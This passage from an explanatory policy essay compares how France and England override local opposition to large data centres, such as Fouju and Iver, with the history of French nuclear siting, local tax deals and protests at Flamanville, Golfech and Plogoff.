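The environmental group FNE 77 accepts that France needs data centres, but "not monsters like this one", says its head, Jean-François Dupont. He worries about exhaust from regular tests of 613 backup generators and about 680 cooling systems releasing PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. Dupont lives about 10 km from Fouju, the village that welcomed the campus. If he is right about the pollution, some of it will reach people who had no vote there.

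The dispute reached the National Assembly while the inquiry was still open. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*, the Green MP Arnaud Bonnet called the month-long inquiry botched. Maud Bregeon, the energy minister, answered that there had been a long consultation and that the government had applied the law. Their claims only partly conflicted, because a procedure can follow every rule and still leave people feeling unheard.

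Bregeon also argued that it was hypocritical to use AI and social networks while leaving other countries to host the data centres, and that having them in France was a matter of digital sovereignty. Bonnet replied that an Emirati fund was putting up €40 billion of the money. Mistral has since reserved up to 200 MW, making the French AI company the campus's first customer. But this is less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of the campus's consumption, so how much the campus adds to French sovereignty depends on who rents the rest.

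#### Six lawsuits and no known ruling

Opponents had filed five lawsuits by 9 October 2026, according to *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), an Atlantico column hostile to the lawsuits. Two weeks later Xavier Blot counted six in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. No court is known to have ruled on them by early December. In France a lawsuit against a permit does not stop construction unless a judge suspends the permit, and the more the developers build in the meantime, the harder it becomes to undo the project.

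It is unclear whether the government gave Fouju the new status. The official timeline lists no such decree. In their GreenVoice petition, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77)*, environmental groups describe the campus as a project of major national interest, yet they ask the mayor to refuse the building permit, which the prefect would decide on under that status. Because the mayor was in favour, it would have made little difference who signed the permit. Article 35 will face a harder test when a decree covers a commune whose mayor would have refused the permit.

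### How English ministers can take a decision from a council

English councils grant or refuse planning permission, but developers can appeal against a refusal. An independent planning inspector usually decides the appeal, sometimes after a public inquiry. The minister responsible for planning can take the final decision from the inspector by "recovering" the appeal, or from the council by "calling in" the application before the council decides.

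Ministers have used appeals to approve several data centres. FTB Chambers' *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* describes three approvals in the Green Belt, the protected land around English cities. One was near Hemel Hempstead, where Three Rivers District Council had refused permission, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Landmark Chambers' *Secretary of State allows Truman Brewery redevelopment appeals* reports that ministers later allowed a much smaller data centre, of about 5,200 square metres, in east London. They followed the inspector's advice there.

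Since early 2026, developers of large data centres have also had a national route. They can ask the minister to accept a project into the system that the Planning Act 2008 created for nationally significant infrastructure, such as power stations and large ports. If the minister agrees, the company applies to the national Planning Inspectorate instead of the council. Inspectors have up to six months to examine the project and three to write a recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide. The resulting development consent order can replace several separate permissions and allow the company to buy land compulsorily, much as a declaration of public utility did for French reactors.

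The council can submit a report on local effects, which the minister must consider, and residents can register to take part, but neither can stop the project. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 also removes developers' legal duty to consult local people before applying, although residents can still comment once an application is in.

The system also relies on national policy statements, which set out how much infrastructure of a given kind the country needs. Once a statement is in force, the minister must normally decide in line with it, and inspectors can disregard objections to the policy itself. A resident could then argue that a data centre is too noisy for its site, but inspectors could disregard the argument that Britain doesn't need it. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case* (2026) says the campaign group and its allies asked the government in February 2026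 for a framework covering the combined environmental effects of all new data centres. People with objections of this kind may have more influence while a national statement is being drafted than at any local hearing.

Two other British policies favour data centres without overriding local consent. In September 2024 the government classed them as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. This status brings government help in preparing for cyberattacks and power cuts. It doesn't grant planning permission, but it gives developers a useful argument when they apply. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it promises faster access to power and help with planning. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire. The government invited local authorities and companies to propose sites, so a zone can start with a local offer, but projects in it still need planning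 permission.

*Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in September that the government, not Central Bedfordshire Council, will make the final decision on a £9.5 billion data centre at a former quarry. The council has not refused the project and will not have the chance to.

### The approval at Iver and what the court case changed

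Iver, a village in Buckinghamshire just outside London, shows what can happen after ministers overrule a council. Developers first proposed three buildings with up to 163,000 square metres of floor space on Woodlands Park, an old landfill site in the Green Belt. A Conservative minister refused the scheme on appeal in October 2023 because of the harm to the Green Belt and the character of the area, according to the law firm CMS.

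The developers, Greystoke Land and Altrad UK, returned with a plan for two buildings totalling 72,000 square metres, less than half the original size. The council refused again in June 2024. Labour won the general election a month later. The new government relaxed Green Belt rules that December, while an inspector was holding an inquiry into the appeal. On 9 July 2025 the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, approved the scheme on behalf of the Secretary of State, as MHCLG's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025) records.

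Building in the Green Belt normally requires "very special circumstances", but the government's new rules had created a category called "grey belt" for land that does little to serve the Green Belt's purposes. The inspector did not think the site qualified. The minister overruled both the inspector and the council on this point, so the developers no longer had to show very special circumstances, according to FTB Chambers.

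The scheme was smaller than the one that failed in 2023, so the change of government cannot explain the whole difference in outcome. But the case suggests that moving decisions to ministers makes them depend on national politics and does not guarantee approval. A later minister with other priorities could use the same power to block data centres that a council wants.

#### A promise that nobody had to keep

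In August 2025 Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan asked the High Court to review the approval. They argued that the minister had not properly considered the climate effects of the 90 MW data centre. The developers had not carried out an environmental impact assessment, which English law requires for projects likely to have significant environmental effects. The government had decided that none was necessary.

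Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* explains the mistake. The government skipped the study because it concluded that the developers would take measures to keep the effects from being significant, but no planning condition or contract obliged them to take those measures.

On 19 January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by Leigh Day, the campaigners' lawyers. Greystoke kept defending the permission. Three days later the High Court allowed the claim to proceed on all grounds, which means the judge found it arguable but had not yet decided it.

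Gowling WLG expected the court to quash the permission and the minister then to refuse the project, but the case seems to have gone differently. According to Foxglove, Greystoke accepted in April that its environmental measures had to be binding through a contract with the council. The campaigners called this a precedent. It may influence other developers, but one company's concession doesn't bind later courts as a judgment would.

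The case made the developer's promises enforceable but did not restore the council's veto. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) acknowledged that the people of Iver still faced a data centre against their wishes. The contract also leaves enforcement to Buckinghamshire Council, which opposed the project.

Leigh Tugwood, who co-chairs a local residents' association, blamed the planning system as well as the developer. Tugwood said residents were "let down by a planning system" that failed to check data centre proposals, and that the country needed a moratorium. This shift from anger at a project to anger at institutions would suggest that those institutions are losing legitimacy, though one campaigner's statement is too little evidence to judge how common the feeling is. The criticism had a solid basis, because the government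 had overruled a council in the name of the national interest and then admitted that it had not properly checked the environmental effects.

### What the locality keeps

Neither country has abolished local decisions. Both have made them easier for the state to replace.

| | France | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally gives building permission | The mayor | The council |
| How the state can take over | A decree gives the project major national interest status, and the prefect handles the permit | A minister decides an appeal, calls in the application or accepts it into the national system |
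| What local people can still do | Comment in consultations and sue | Comment, give evidence and sue |
| What the host community may gain | Local tax revenue | Payments and works to offset the project's effects |

Most English data centres still go through councils, and some councils approve them willingly. In October 2026 Buckinghamshire Council, which ministers had overruled at Iver, approved an 18-acre Amazon data centre with 27 backup generators despite concerns about air quality. Amazon will pay £600,000 to offset its air pollution (Udinmwen, *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25*, 2026). Hertsmere, north of London, approved a data centre in the Green Belt that came with £2 million for buses (Jones Day, *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts*, 2025).

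English law lets a council count such payments in a project's favour only if they deal with the project's effects, so developers cannot buy permission. A council can still bargain over what those effects are and how to reduce them. Its position weakens if the developer expects to win on appeal, because a minister may decide instead if the council holds out for more. The power to override can therefore change the terms of a deal even when no minister uses it. A French mayor who expects a decree would face similar pressure.

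Local approval doesn't end disputes either. Central Bedfordshire Council, which has lost the Stewartby decision to the government, approved another large data centre, at Houghton Regis, without an environmental impact assessment. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reports that Foxglove is preparing a legal challenge to that permission too.

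## How did France choose its reactor sites and win over host towns?

The French state had more power over its villages in the 1970s than it has today. Until the decentralisation laws of the early 1980s, mayors signed building permits on the state's behalf, so a village could not legally refuse a reactor. Mayors now have their own authority over permits, though the state can take it away by decree.

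In late 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to countries that had supported Israel in that year's war, and the price soared. France got about 70% of its energy from imported oil, while Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal, according to *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025), a Works in Progress article that recommends the French programme to other countries.

The government responded with the Messmer plan of March 1974, which began with 13 power stations. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned electricity company, ordered 16 reactors that year, as many as in all previous years combined. Planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, doubling every decade, and the plan allowed for up to 170 reactors by 2000. Cornwell reported talk of 200 reactors.

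The government had second thoughts within a year, but they changed little at first. In February 1975 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his planners settled on 12 stations for 1976 and 1977 together, the minimum under Messmer's plan of six or seven a year, and left later years undecided. The number of working reactors rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. Demand grew far more slowly than the planners had forecast, and from 1984 the government allowed only one new reactor a year.

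EDF built reactors quickly, in about six years each, partly because it ordered a standard design in bulk and kept a list of pre-screened sites, so it did not have to justify each reactor from scratch.

### Flamanville, from the site list to the grid

EDF says the site of its plant at Golfech, in the south-west, was chosen for its geology (EDF (2026)). The geographer Meyer (2014) writes in *Du « pays perdu » du Blayais à l'« émirat de Saint-Vulbas »* that the industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, also made distance from cities a general rule in 1974 to keep opposition small. Of the 19 communes that host French nuclear power stations, 17 were rural, had no industry and were losing people.

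Flamanville, on the Normandy coast, lost its industry when its iron mine closed in 1962. Residents learned from a regional newspaper on 30 November 1974 that their town was on the list. The dates that follow come from Commune de Flamanville's *Flamanville Il y a 50 ans* (2025), a commemorative history that celebrates the plant but also covers the dispute over it.

The village council voted for the project on 20 December, within three weeks of the news, and the departmental council followed on 10 January 1975. The haste split the village. Workers wanted jobs, and the roads, school and town hall needed repair. Farmers feared losing their land, and fishermen feared for the sea. The mayor, Henri Varin, who had once worked as a diver at the mine, received personal threats. He proposed a vote and organised a trip to a working nuclear plant at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, on the Loire, to show residents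 what a reactor had done for another village.

On 6 April 1975, Flamanville voted for the plant by 435 to 248, with a turnout of 81%. According to Works in Progress, councillors had campaigned on lower local taxes and free electricity.

The result was not binding, and it did not end the dispute. A week later more than 5,000 people marched against the plant, many of them from Brittany and other parts of Normandy. In February 1977 farmers tore down part of the fence and occupied the site. Local supporters of the plant, most of them workers, then blocked the road to the protesters' camp for three days and called the protesters tourists.

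Meanwhile, the formal procedure required the state to hold a public inquiry before declaring a project to be of public utility. Officials left the project's file in nearby town halls for some weeks, along with a register in which anyone could write. A commission then gave the government its opinion. The declaration allowed EDF to force landowners to sell. A separate licence covered the reactor's safety.

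The state published Flamanville's declaration of public utility on 24 December 1977. Contractors had marked the start of work nine days earlier by dynamiting the Thyssen tower, a landmark of the iron-mining days. They then blasted away the cliff, including a sea cave where, according to legend, a saint killed a dragon. The first reactor began supplying the grid on 4 December 1985, eleven years after the newspaper report.

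| Step | Who could object | What an objection could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| EDF's list of sites | Nobody formally, since EDF screened sites before villagers heard of them | Pressure on EDF to look elsewhere |
| Consultation of councils | Village, departmental and regional councils | Delay and embarrassment, but no veto |
| Public inquiry | Anyone, by writing in the register | A critical report, which the government could overrule |
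| Declaration of public utility | Residents, associations and councils, in court | Cancellation in principle, though work could go on during the case |
| Expropriation | Landowners | A better price |
| Reactor licence | In practice, experts inside the state and EDF | Changes to the design |

### Why courts and parliament were little help

In the United States and Britain, opponents used lawsuits and long public inquiries to delay reactors and keep the argument about them going. French law gave opponents little chance to do the same, though Works in Progress slightly overstates this by saying it gave them none. Residents could ask the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to cancel a declaration of public utility, and since a 1971 ruling its judges had weighed a project's benefits against its drawbacks. But the judges seldom questioned the government's judgment on large national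 programmes, and going to court did not halt construction.

Opponents also had few mistakes to challenge in court, because EDF did not have to study the environmental effects of a plant at a particular site until 1979. Work on 37 of the 57 reactors now operating began in the 1970s, so the state had chosen the sites for most of the fleet before the requirement took effect. Flamanville's declaration came more than a year before the requirement, so a farmer there in 1977 could not sue over a missing environmental study as the campaigners at Iver could.

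The public had no better chance to influence safety rules. EDF, the Atomic Energy Commission and other government experts worked out the rules among themselves in what they called a "technical dialogue", and published almost nothing. British and American observers called the method "French cooking".

Parliament had almost no legal oversight of nuclear policy. The 1958 constitution had made the president strong and the legislature weak, and EDF and the ministries made the decisions. Most large parties wanted the programme anyway, because France had so little fuel of its own. The Communists drew votes from the nuclear workforce and supported the programme, unlike Communist parties in many other European countries. François Mitterrand, the Socialist leader, was one of the few prominent sceptics, so opponents of reactors had some reason to hope for a Socialist victory.

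### Golfech voted no and got a plant anyway

Golfech was a village of about 450 people on the river Garonne, between Toulouse and Agen. In June 1975, two months after Flamanville's vote, 21 communes in the area voted on a plant there, and 82.3% of the valid votes were against. The figure comes from an opponents' motion that appears in *De Golfech à Sivens* (2014), a chronology by the anti-nuclear activists of Collectif La Rotonde. Works in Progress, which is pro-nuclear, also calls the result overwhelming.

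The two votes covered different groups of people. At Flamanville only the host village voted, and it stood to collect the plant's taxes. At Golfech most voters lived in neighbouring communes, which would see the plant but get much less of its money. The Golfech total combines the village with its neighbours, so the village itself may have been less hostile. The local economies also differed. Workers at Flamanville were still looking for something to replace the mine, while farmers' unions around Golfech joined the opposition.

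The regional council of Midi-Pyrénées voted against the plant in July 1978 and again in October 1980, and the council of the department, Tarn-et-Garonne, opposed it in January 1979. When the public inquiry opened in October 1979, nine of 16 communes refused to keep the inquiry files in their town halls, so the authorities used vans as substitute town halls, guarded by riot police.

*Enquête d'hostilité publique* (CRAS, 2013) reprints a 1980 account of the next two months from an anti-nuclear newspaper. According to that account, more than 450 people, including the local member of parliament and the president of the departmental council, tore pages out of the registers and let the police arrest them. It also alleges police beatings, including one that broke a town employee's rib. The source is partisan, but the specific officials it lists among those arrested suggest that opposition went far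 beyond activists. The inquiry closed on 21 December 1979.

Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981, and on 30 July his government suspended five nuclear projects, including Golfech. In October parliament approved a new procedure. If the communes around a site voted against a reactor, the decision would pass to the regional council, and if the region also refused, to parliament, where the Socialists had a large majority.

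The communes around Golfech voted no again, but on 10 November 1981 the regional council, which had refused the plant twice, accepted it by 39 votes to 14, with 21 abstentions. Only the Socialists voted in favour, although their party's local sections in Tarn-et-Garonne had opposed the plant by 87% a month before. As conditions, the council wanted work for local firms and workers, stronger environmental protection, a commission to keep the public informed, and a review of how the region and the local authorities would share the money. Nine days later the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, gave assurances on these points and authorised two reactors instead of the four the site's director had been planning for.

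In February 1982 EDF signed an agreement with the regional authorities that promised 10 million francs a year during construction and 6 million a year once the plant was running. It also promised priority for regional companies and workers and several environmental measures. According to Works in Progress, which reports these sums, the agreement calmed local opposition considerably.

The dates suggest that the money played a smaller role. The region had changed its vote three months before the agreement, and the government had already approved the plant. Contractors had a fenced site and offices there in 1981, and unions had demonstrated that August against the suspension of work. Opponents had also just lost their last political ally. After six years of votes, petitions and arrests, many may have concluded that nothing would make a difference. Some had gone further, and in November 1981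 unknown groups bombed EDF installations in the region.

The sum was also not very large. Ten million francs in 1982 would be roughly €4 million today, while the smaller plant at Fessenheim, in Alsace, was paying €14 million a year in local taxes around 2010. Golfech would have received taxes of that kind without any agreement. But those went mainly to the commune and its neighbours, and the regional council had held up the project. The agreement seems to have been a way of giving a share to the region, whose vote Paris had needed.

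#### Golfech asks for more

Fifty years after the vote, local leaders want two more reactors at Golfech. In February 2026 the prefects, the region, the neighbouring departments and the local mayors set up a committee to support the bid, according to Préfecture de la région Occitanie's *Comité stratégique d'appui et d'accompagnement de la candidature EPR2 de Golfech* (2026). They expect more than 10,000 jobs. Jean-Michel Baylet, who leads the local group of communes, said a "large consensus" supported the project. CRAS names his family among those who tore up the inquiry registers in 1979.

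Golfech has a competitor in Blayais, near Bordeaux, which has also asked for a pair of reactors, according to the Conseil départemental de Lot-et-Garonne's *Motion relative à l'extension de la centrale nucléaire de Golfech* (2024). Places that already have reactors now compete for new ones, in large part because of the tax revenue.

### How the tax worked

A French commune could tax the businesses on its territory, including nuclear plants. Until 1975 the tax was the *patente*, which depended on a firm's location, type of activity and sometimes estimated turnover. The *taxe professionnelle* that replaced it was based on a firm's fixed assets and, for a time, its wages. Assessors estimated the value of industrial buildings and machines from their original cost, which was very high for a reactor. The commune applied its own rate to that value and kept the money.

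Suppose the shops and workshops in a village of 1,000 people have a taxable value of 2 million francs. A 10% tax would raise 200,000 francs, or 200 per resident. A reactor with a taxable value of 100 million francs would increase the revenue to 10.2 million, or 10,200 per resident. The council could then halve the rate to attract other companies and still collect about 25 times as much tax as before.

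How much a nuclear plant benefits each resident depends on the size of the commune as well as the size of the reactor. French communes with nuclear plants have about 3,000 people on average, according to Meyer, against 10,000 in Germany, so the same payment is worth more than three times as much per resident. A British power station would have benefited its hosts even less, because the central government takes most of the business taxes that councils collect.

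Avoine, a commune on the Loire, hosted EDF's first reactors. Its yearly revenue rose from tens of thousands of francs in the mid-1950s to nine million in the mid-1960s, and its neighbours called it the Kuwait of Indre-et-Loire, after its department. By the time EDF published its list of sites in the 1970s, any mayor could visit Avoine and see from its roads and public buildings what to expect.

The figures below come from Works in Progress, except those for Saint-Vulbas, which are Meyer's.

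| Place | What residents got | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Avoine | Residence tax of 0.1% | 12% on average in the region |
| Fessenheim | Residence tax of 9% | 13% in similar communes nearby |
| Saint-Vulbas | Council budget of €6,585 per resident in 2012 | About a tenth of that in communes of its size |
| All 19 host communes | About €450 per resident in subsidies or benefits from the council in 2012 | €35 on average in France |

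The last row shows what councils gave residents and local groups, which is much less than what they collected. By Meyer's figures, Flamanville's revenue per resident was about four times the average for communes of its size, and Paluel's, further along the coast, was about 17 times the average. Councils spent the money on visible projects. Chooz, with 800 people, has a library of more than 100,000 items and has given its residents free fast internet and 120 television channels since 1999. Saint-Vulbas built an international congress centre.

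Some of the money also went to other communes. In February 1978 the prefect created a district around Flamanville to share the plant's revenue among several communes, which used it for a swimming pool, a music school and a marina. Departments also had funds for sharing the tax with "disadvantaged" communes near large plants, and they defined the term broadly. In Tarn-et-Garonne, Golfech's department, 169 communes qualified, or 80% of the total. But Meyer found that the money made no real difference to most of their budgets.

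From 1975 the state also paid for some of the roads and other infrastructure that construction required. EDF at first housed its staff in separate estates, some with their own schools and shops, which resentful locals came to see as colonies. From 1977 it built smaller estates next to the old villages, paid staff to live elsewhere and gave preference to local recruits. It sponsored sports teams, charities and later environmental groups, one of which it co-founded beside the Fessenheim plant. German operators did little of this.

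France abolished the *taxe professionnelle* in 2010 because the government thought it made companies less competitive. Mayors of host communes, which had once had no say over a reactor, were among the first to protest, and members of parliament from nuclear areas took up their case. The head of the national mayors' association warned that no commune might ever again accept a nuclear plant. The new law included a special tax of €2,913 per megawatt on nuclear plants, with half going to communes and their groupings. Meyer found that Fessenheim's plant paid €14 million both before and after the reform.

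The system still works much as it did. In April 2026 Flamanville's council kept its tax rates unchanged on buildings with a forecast taxable value of about €68.7 million, according to Commune de Flamanville's *Procès-verbal du conseil municipal de Flamanville* (2026). West Virginia's data centre law seems stingy by comparison, since it leaves the host county 30% of the new property tax.

### What happened when Fessenheim closed

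François Hollande won the presidency in 2012 after promising to close Fessenheim, France's oldest working plant. On 13 December that year, 150 workers and local elected officials blocked the gates to keep out the official he had put in charge of the closure. The mayor of a nearby village, a former mayor of Fessenheim and a former head of the local group of communes founded an association to save the plant. The group of communes also asked the Conseil d'État to cancel the decree that created the official's post. Five trade unions also opposed the closure, and some EDF engineers threatened not to disconnect the reactors.

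They had a lot to lose. Insee (2014), the national statistics office, counted 850 direct jobs, another 510 at suppliers and contractors, and 550 supported by these workers' spending. Including the workers' families, nearly 5,000 people depended on the plant for their living. They would also lose €14 million a year in taxes.

The two reactors shut in 2020 under Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron. Ministère de la Transition écologique (2020) promised that the closure would not harm the employees, the area or its residents, and cited a plan for the area's future that 13 partners had signed a year earlier. But in L'Express (2026), Meyer described money flying away and tensions across the area. The magazine reports that wind and solar developers now copy the nuclear model of winning acceptance through local taxes, but try to avoid making communes depend on them.

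When the German government decided in 2011 to close all its reactors, no comparable protest formed around the plants. Germany's larger communes had spread the money more thinly and the operators had not built local ties, so the communes lost less from the closures and had less reason to fight them.

The state overrode local wishes at Fessenheim a second time when it closed the plant. A village that hosts a data centre could also lose it against its wishes. Fouju might depend on its AI campus within a few years, and a company can leave with less warning than a government gives.

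### Willing hosts or bought silence

Works in Progress credits the tax with making communities enthusiastic and turning mayors into lobbyists for new reactors. The best evidence for this is Flamanville, where residents voted yes before the plant had paid them anything, on a high turnout and with opponents campaigning freely. Thirty years later, its mayor welcomed a public debate on a third reactor by recalling the 1975 vote as the start of a new era, according to the Commission particulière du débat public's *Débat public EPR « Tête de série »* (2005). Golfech's bid for more reactors also suggests that people there did more than put up with the ones they have.

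The opposing view starts with how the state chose the sites. Ministers wanted villages that were poor, shrinking and far from cities because they expected such places to object least. Flamanville's workers had waited more than twelve years for something to replace the mine when the state offered them a reactor. People who take unattractive jobs for want of better ones are generally said to have consented, since they could have refused. A village could not refuse a reactor, so its silence might have meant approval, or only that it had decided to take the money because the plant was coming anyway.

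Host communes' later enthusiasm for their reactors is weaker evidence of local consent than it looks, because their populations changed. Saint-Vulbas's population grew by 300% between 1962 and 2010, compared with 75% in its department, and Belleville-sur-Loire's grew by 340%, compared with 6% in its department. Many of the newcomers worked for EDF and earned well above the French average. At Blayais, 40 of the plant's 1,300 employees held elected office. Around Fessenheim, at least one mayor, three deputy mayors and numerous councillors worked at the plant. When such a council lobbies for its reactor, some of its members are lobbying for their own jobs.

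Comparisons of tax rates and swimming pools cover only the 19 host communes, where EDF succeeded. They leave out villages that fought off a reactor, as Plogoff did in Brittany, so evidence from the hosts alone makes the system look better than it was.

Support also fell with distance. Meyer's map of council motions in Alsace shows that councils near the Fessenheim plant supported it, while others elsewhere in the region called for its closure. This fits the vote at Golfech, where the electorate reached well beyond the village that would collect the tax. The money seems to have won over the communes that received it and barely changed opinion in the rest.

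The tax probably did more to keep communes loyal than to win their agreement in the first place. It gave hosts a stake that grew every year, and by the 1980s few would have wanted to give it up. This shows real support for the plant, but it is weaker evidence that people thought the state had the right to choose them, because by then they liked what the state was choosing. Fessenheim's officials accepted decisions from Paris as long as the reactors kept running, but when Paris decided to close them, the officials went to court and protested at the plant's gates.

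Golfech may offer a better test of local opinion. The committee behind its bid has working groups on land, training, business, transport and water, but its announcement mentions no vote of residents. A new vote in the 21 communes that voted in 1975 would show whether the neighbours now share the consensus that their leaders describe.

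## What did protest change in the French nuclear programme?

Residents of Plogoff, in Brittany, and of Golfech fought EDF in much the same way. Local councils refused to handle the public inquiry files, and police guarded the vans that stood in for the town halls during the inquiries. The Socialist government elected in 1981 reconsidered both projects, then dropped Plogoff and went ahead with Golfech. Both projects involved the same law, company and ministers, so comparing them is a good way to see what protest could achieve in France.

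### From Bugey to Creys-Malville

French opponents held their first demonstrations against nuclear power stations in 1971, at Fessenheim in Alsace and at Bugey, on the Rhône near Lyon. About 15,000 people came to Bugey, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear movement in France*, and protests followed at nearly every planned site. Between 1975 and 1977, some 175,000 people took part in ten demonstrations. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), judge that no other European anti-nuclear movement mobilised as many people at the time.

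The movement's most prominent target was Superphénix, a reactor at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon. Ordinary reactors mainly use a form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Superphénix was a fast breeder, which turns much of the rest into plutonium and uses that as fuel too. A 1981 French Senate report estimated that breeders could get a hundred times more energy from the same uranium. Opponents feared plutonium partly because it can also be used in bombs.

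On 31 July 1977 about 60,000 people marched towards the site in heavy rain. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Memento Malville*, an activist history, says that 5,000 gendarmes, soldiers with police duties, fired 2,500 blast grenades. One killed a marcher, Vital Michalon. Two other marchers were maimed, about a hundred people were injured and a gendarme lost a hand. According to Pastural's television report *Twentieth anniversary of the death of Vital Michalon*, the authorities at first said that Michalon had died of a heart attack.

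Opponents disagreed about what to do next. Tribune socialiste's *Le nucléaire tue* (1977), a statement by the small Unified Socialist Party (PSU), held that the government had wanted a fight and that a tiny minority of marchers had fallen into the trap. The PSU called for a broader mass movement, an inquiry into the police, and a debate with the rest of the left about its nuclear policy. The regular protests at planned sites ended with Creys-Malville, according to Nuclear Heritage Network, and people had good reason to stay away from marches on a guarded site. But Michalon's death did not end mass protest, as the largest crowds came three years later in Brittany.

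The 1977 march did not stop Superphénix. Builders completed the reactor in 1985, and it had repeated problems with its sodium, according to EBSCO's *European Nations Open Superphénix*. It shut permanently in 1998, 21 years after the march, once the Greens had joined a coalition government. By then, its poor performance had given ministers a reason to close it that was separate from the protest.

### Plogoff

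Plogoff is a commune near the Pointe du Raz, at the western tip of Brittany. In 1975 regional and departmental bodies agreed in principle to a Breton power station with four reactors and a capacity of 5,200 MW, and EDF considered five sites. Gilles Simon, who wrote a history of the opposition to the power station, traces it to meetings in 1974 in a bistro in Erdeven, one of the five sites. EDF quickly ruled out Erdeven and Ploumoguer because of strong protest, although Ploumoguer was also thought to be too close to the city of Brest.

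In June 1976 EDF sent engineers to drill test holes at Plogoff. The mayor, Jean-Marie Kerloch, helped found a defence committee, and residents barricaded the roads into the commune for three days until the engineers gave up. In 1978 the committee set up a company to hold farmland on the site, which would slow expropriation. The committee copied the idea from farmers on the Larzac plateau in southern France, who were resisting the expansion of an army camp.

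The elected bodies above the village level sided with EDF. On 29 November 1978 the council of Finistère, Plogoff's department, voted 28 to 17 for a plant there.

The public inquiry files reached Plogoff's town hall on 30 January 1980, and opponents burned them the same afternoon. The next day the authorities opened the inquiry anyway, in hired vans that served as "annex town halls". Seven squadrons of gendarmes with armoured vehicles and a helicopter protected the vans.

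The inquiry lasted six weeks. Women from the village, many of them sailors' wives who ran their households alone, spent hours each day in front of the gendarmes, talking to them and wearing down the younger ones. At five o'clock, as the vans prepared to leave, men and activists from elsewhere joined them. These evenings often turned violent, with protesters throwing stones and petrol bombs and gendarmes using grenades. On 14 March, the last day, gendarmes fired 85 tear gas grenades of one type alone.

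The public inquiry at Plogoff was meant to find out what residents thought, but anyone who wanted to write in the register had to pass armed police in full view of the neighbours. That would have put off the plant's supporters as well as its opponents, so the registers probably recorded little of what either side thought.

Two days after the inquiry closed, 50,000 people demonstrated. At Pentecost, in late May, between 100,000 and 150,000 came to Plogoff, according to La Vie des idées (2011). The first anti-nuclear demonstration by Bretons, in 1973, had drawn no more than 90 people.

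At a rally in Brest on 9 April 1981, a month before the presidential election, Mitterrand promised that Plogoff would not be in his nuclear plan. He won, and by 1 June the new government had halted the project. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mitterrand 'freezes' French nuclear energy program* contrasted this with the previous president's habit of overriding all opposition. Ministers confirmed on 3 June that they had abandoned the project, along with the army camp extension at Larzac. According to Simon, opponents still had to negotiate with the Socialists after the election. Brittany's neighbours bore part of the burden, because EDF added two 600 MW coal-fired units at Cordemais, on the Loire estuary, in 1983 and 1984.

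### Why Plogoff won and Golfech lost

The Golfech plant had faced far more opposition from elected bodies than Plogoff's had.

| | Plogoff | Golfech |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental council | In favour, 28–17, in 1978 | Against in 1979, in favour 15–7 in November 1981 |
| Regional bodies | Advisory economic council in favour in 1978 | Regional council against in 1978 and 1980, in favour 39–14 in November 1981 |
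| Work on the site before the 1981 election | Test drilling, which residents blocked | Demolition from October 1980 |
| Decision in 1981 | Abandoned in June | Suspended in July, approved in November with two reactors instead of four |

The government built Golfech and dropped Plogoff, the opposite of what elected councils had voted for. Golfech's opponents also had the local vote of 1975 and a petition with 33,000 signatures, according to Collectif La Rotonde, but these did not stop the plant.

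The most obvious difference between Plogoff and Golfech is Mitterrand's promise. He had named Plogoff in front of a Breton crowd, and breaking his word within weeks of taking office would have been politically damaging. Golfech's opponents thought he owed them something too, but they had less to hold him to. Crowd size probably affected which site got the promise. The march at Golfech on 29 November 1981 drew between 4,000 and 7,000 people, a small fraction of the Pentecost crowd at Plogoff.

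Golfech, unlike Plogoff, also had a workforce that stood to lose from cancellation. EDF had begun demolishing buildings there in October 1980, according to the press cuttings in CRAS's *Territoire libre à Golfech 1980/1981* (2016). The site's director had expected four reactors to bring 3,600 jobs, and unions demonstrated to get work restarted.

The timing of the two decisions also mattered. The government cancelled Plogoff before it had worked out an energy policy. It decided on Golfech in the autumn, after a parliamentary debate, when it knew how many reactors it wanted. Because parliament had the final say, the region could either accept with conditions or expect to be overruled. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, adds that the government and EDF threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

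Some opponents were soon bargaining. The Left Radicals voted against the plant in the regional council because they had promised voters they would. Nine days later Evelyne-Jeanne Baylet, the Radical who presided over the departmental council, brought the prime minister her party's amendments. In them, the party asked him to guarantee money for the host communes and the department, because it feared that the region would take it all.

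Besides the bombings at Golfech in November 1981, unknown people shot at the site's guards, and police detained more than 60 people in nine days for cutting its fence. These events make it hard to accept the claim in Reflets de la physique, a French physics magazine, that the dispute there was more peaceful than the one at Plogoff. According to Collectif La Rotonde, the regional anti-nuclear coordination also asked supporters to send their voter cards back to Mitterrand, whom it accused of taking their votes and forgetting the favour. The appeal attacked elections themselves, which makes it a clearer sign of lost legitimacy than any march, though it is not known how many people sent their cards.

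On 25 November the government lifted the freeze it had imposed on the five sites in July. Work resumed at Golfech, Cattenom and Chooz, and studies continued for Civaux and Le Pellerin, near Nantes. EDF built reactors at all of them except Le Pellerin, which the government dropped in 1983, again in line with a promise by Mitterrand.

### Closed states, courts and elites

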